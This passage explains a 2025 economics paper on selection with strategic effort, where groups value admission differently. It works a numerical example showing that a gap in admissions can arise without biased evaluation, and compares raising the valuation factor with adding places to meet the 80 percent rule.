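*Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models candidates who choose their effort. A candidate's score is initial ability plus effort, and effort has a cost. The evaluation is fair, and the groups differ only in how much they think a place is worth. Members of one group may, for example, expect lower pay afterwards. The disadvantaged group's valuations are those of the advantaged group multiplied by a factor ρ ≤ 1.

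When there are very many candidates, the equilibrium has a threshold t. Candidates whose valuation and initial ability add up to at least t make just enough effort to reach t, and everyone else makes none. The threshold adjusts so that the number of people who find the effort worthwhile equals the number of places.

Suppose initial ability is zero for everyone, the groups are the same size, the advantaged group's valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, ρ is 0.8, and there are places for a fifth of all candidates. The threshold is then 0.711, and 28.9 percent of the advantaged group and 11.1 percent of the disadvantaged group get in. The first institution in the example above had the same numbers, but there the evaluation was biased and nobody chose their effort. One could not tell from the admission figures alone whether the gap came from biased evaluation or from candidates' choices about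 effort. The remedies would be quite different, because structured interviews and better-trained interviewers would do nothing for candidates who have decided that the prize isn't worth the work.

Celis, Huang and colleagues look for the cheapest way to reach a fairness target by raising ρ or offering more places. One such target is the 80 percent rule, which requires a representation ratio of at least 0.8. In the example, the ratio is 0.38. To reach 0.8, an institution could raise ρ from 0.8 to about 0.95, perhaps by narrowing the pay gap that graduates expect, or keep ρ unchanged and admit half of all candidates instead of a fifth. Raising ρ also raises the threshold and with it the merit of those selected, while adding places lowers both.
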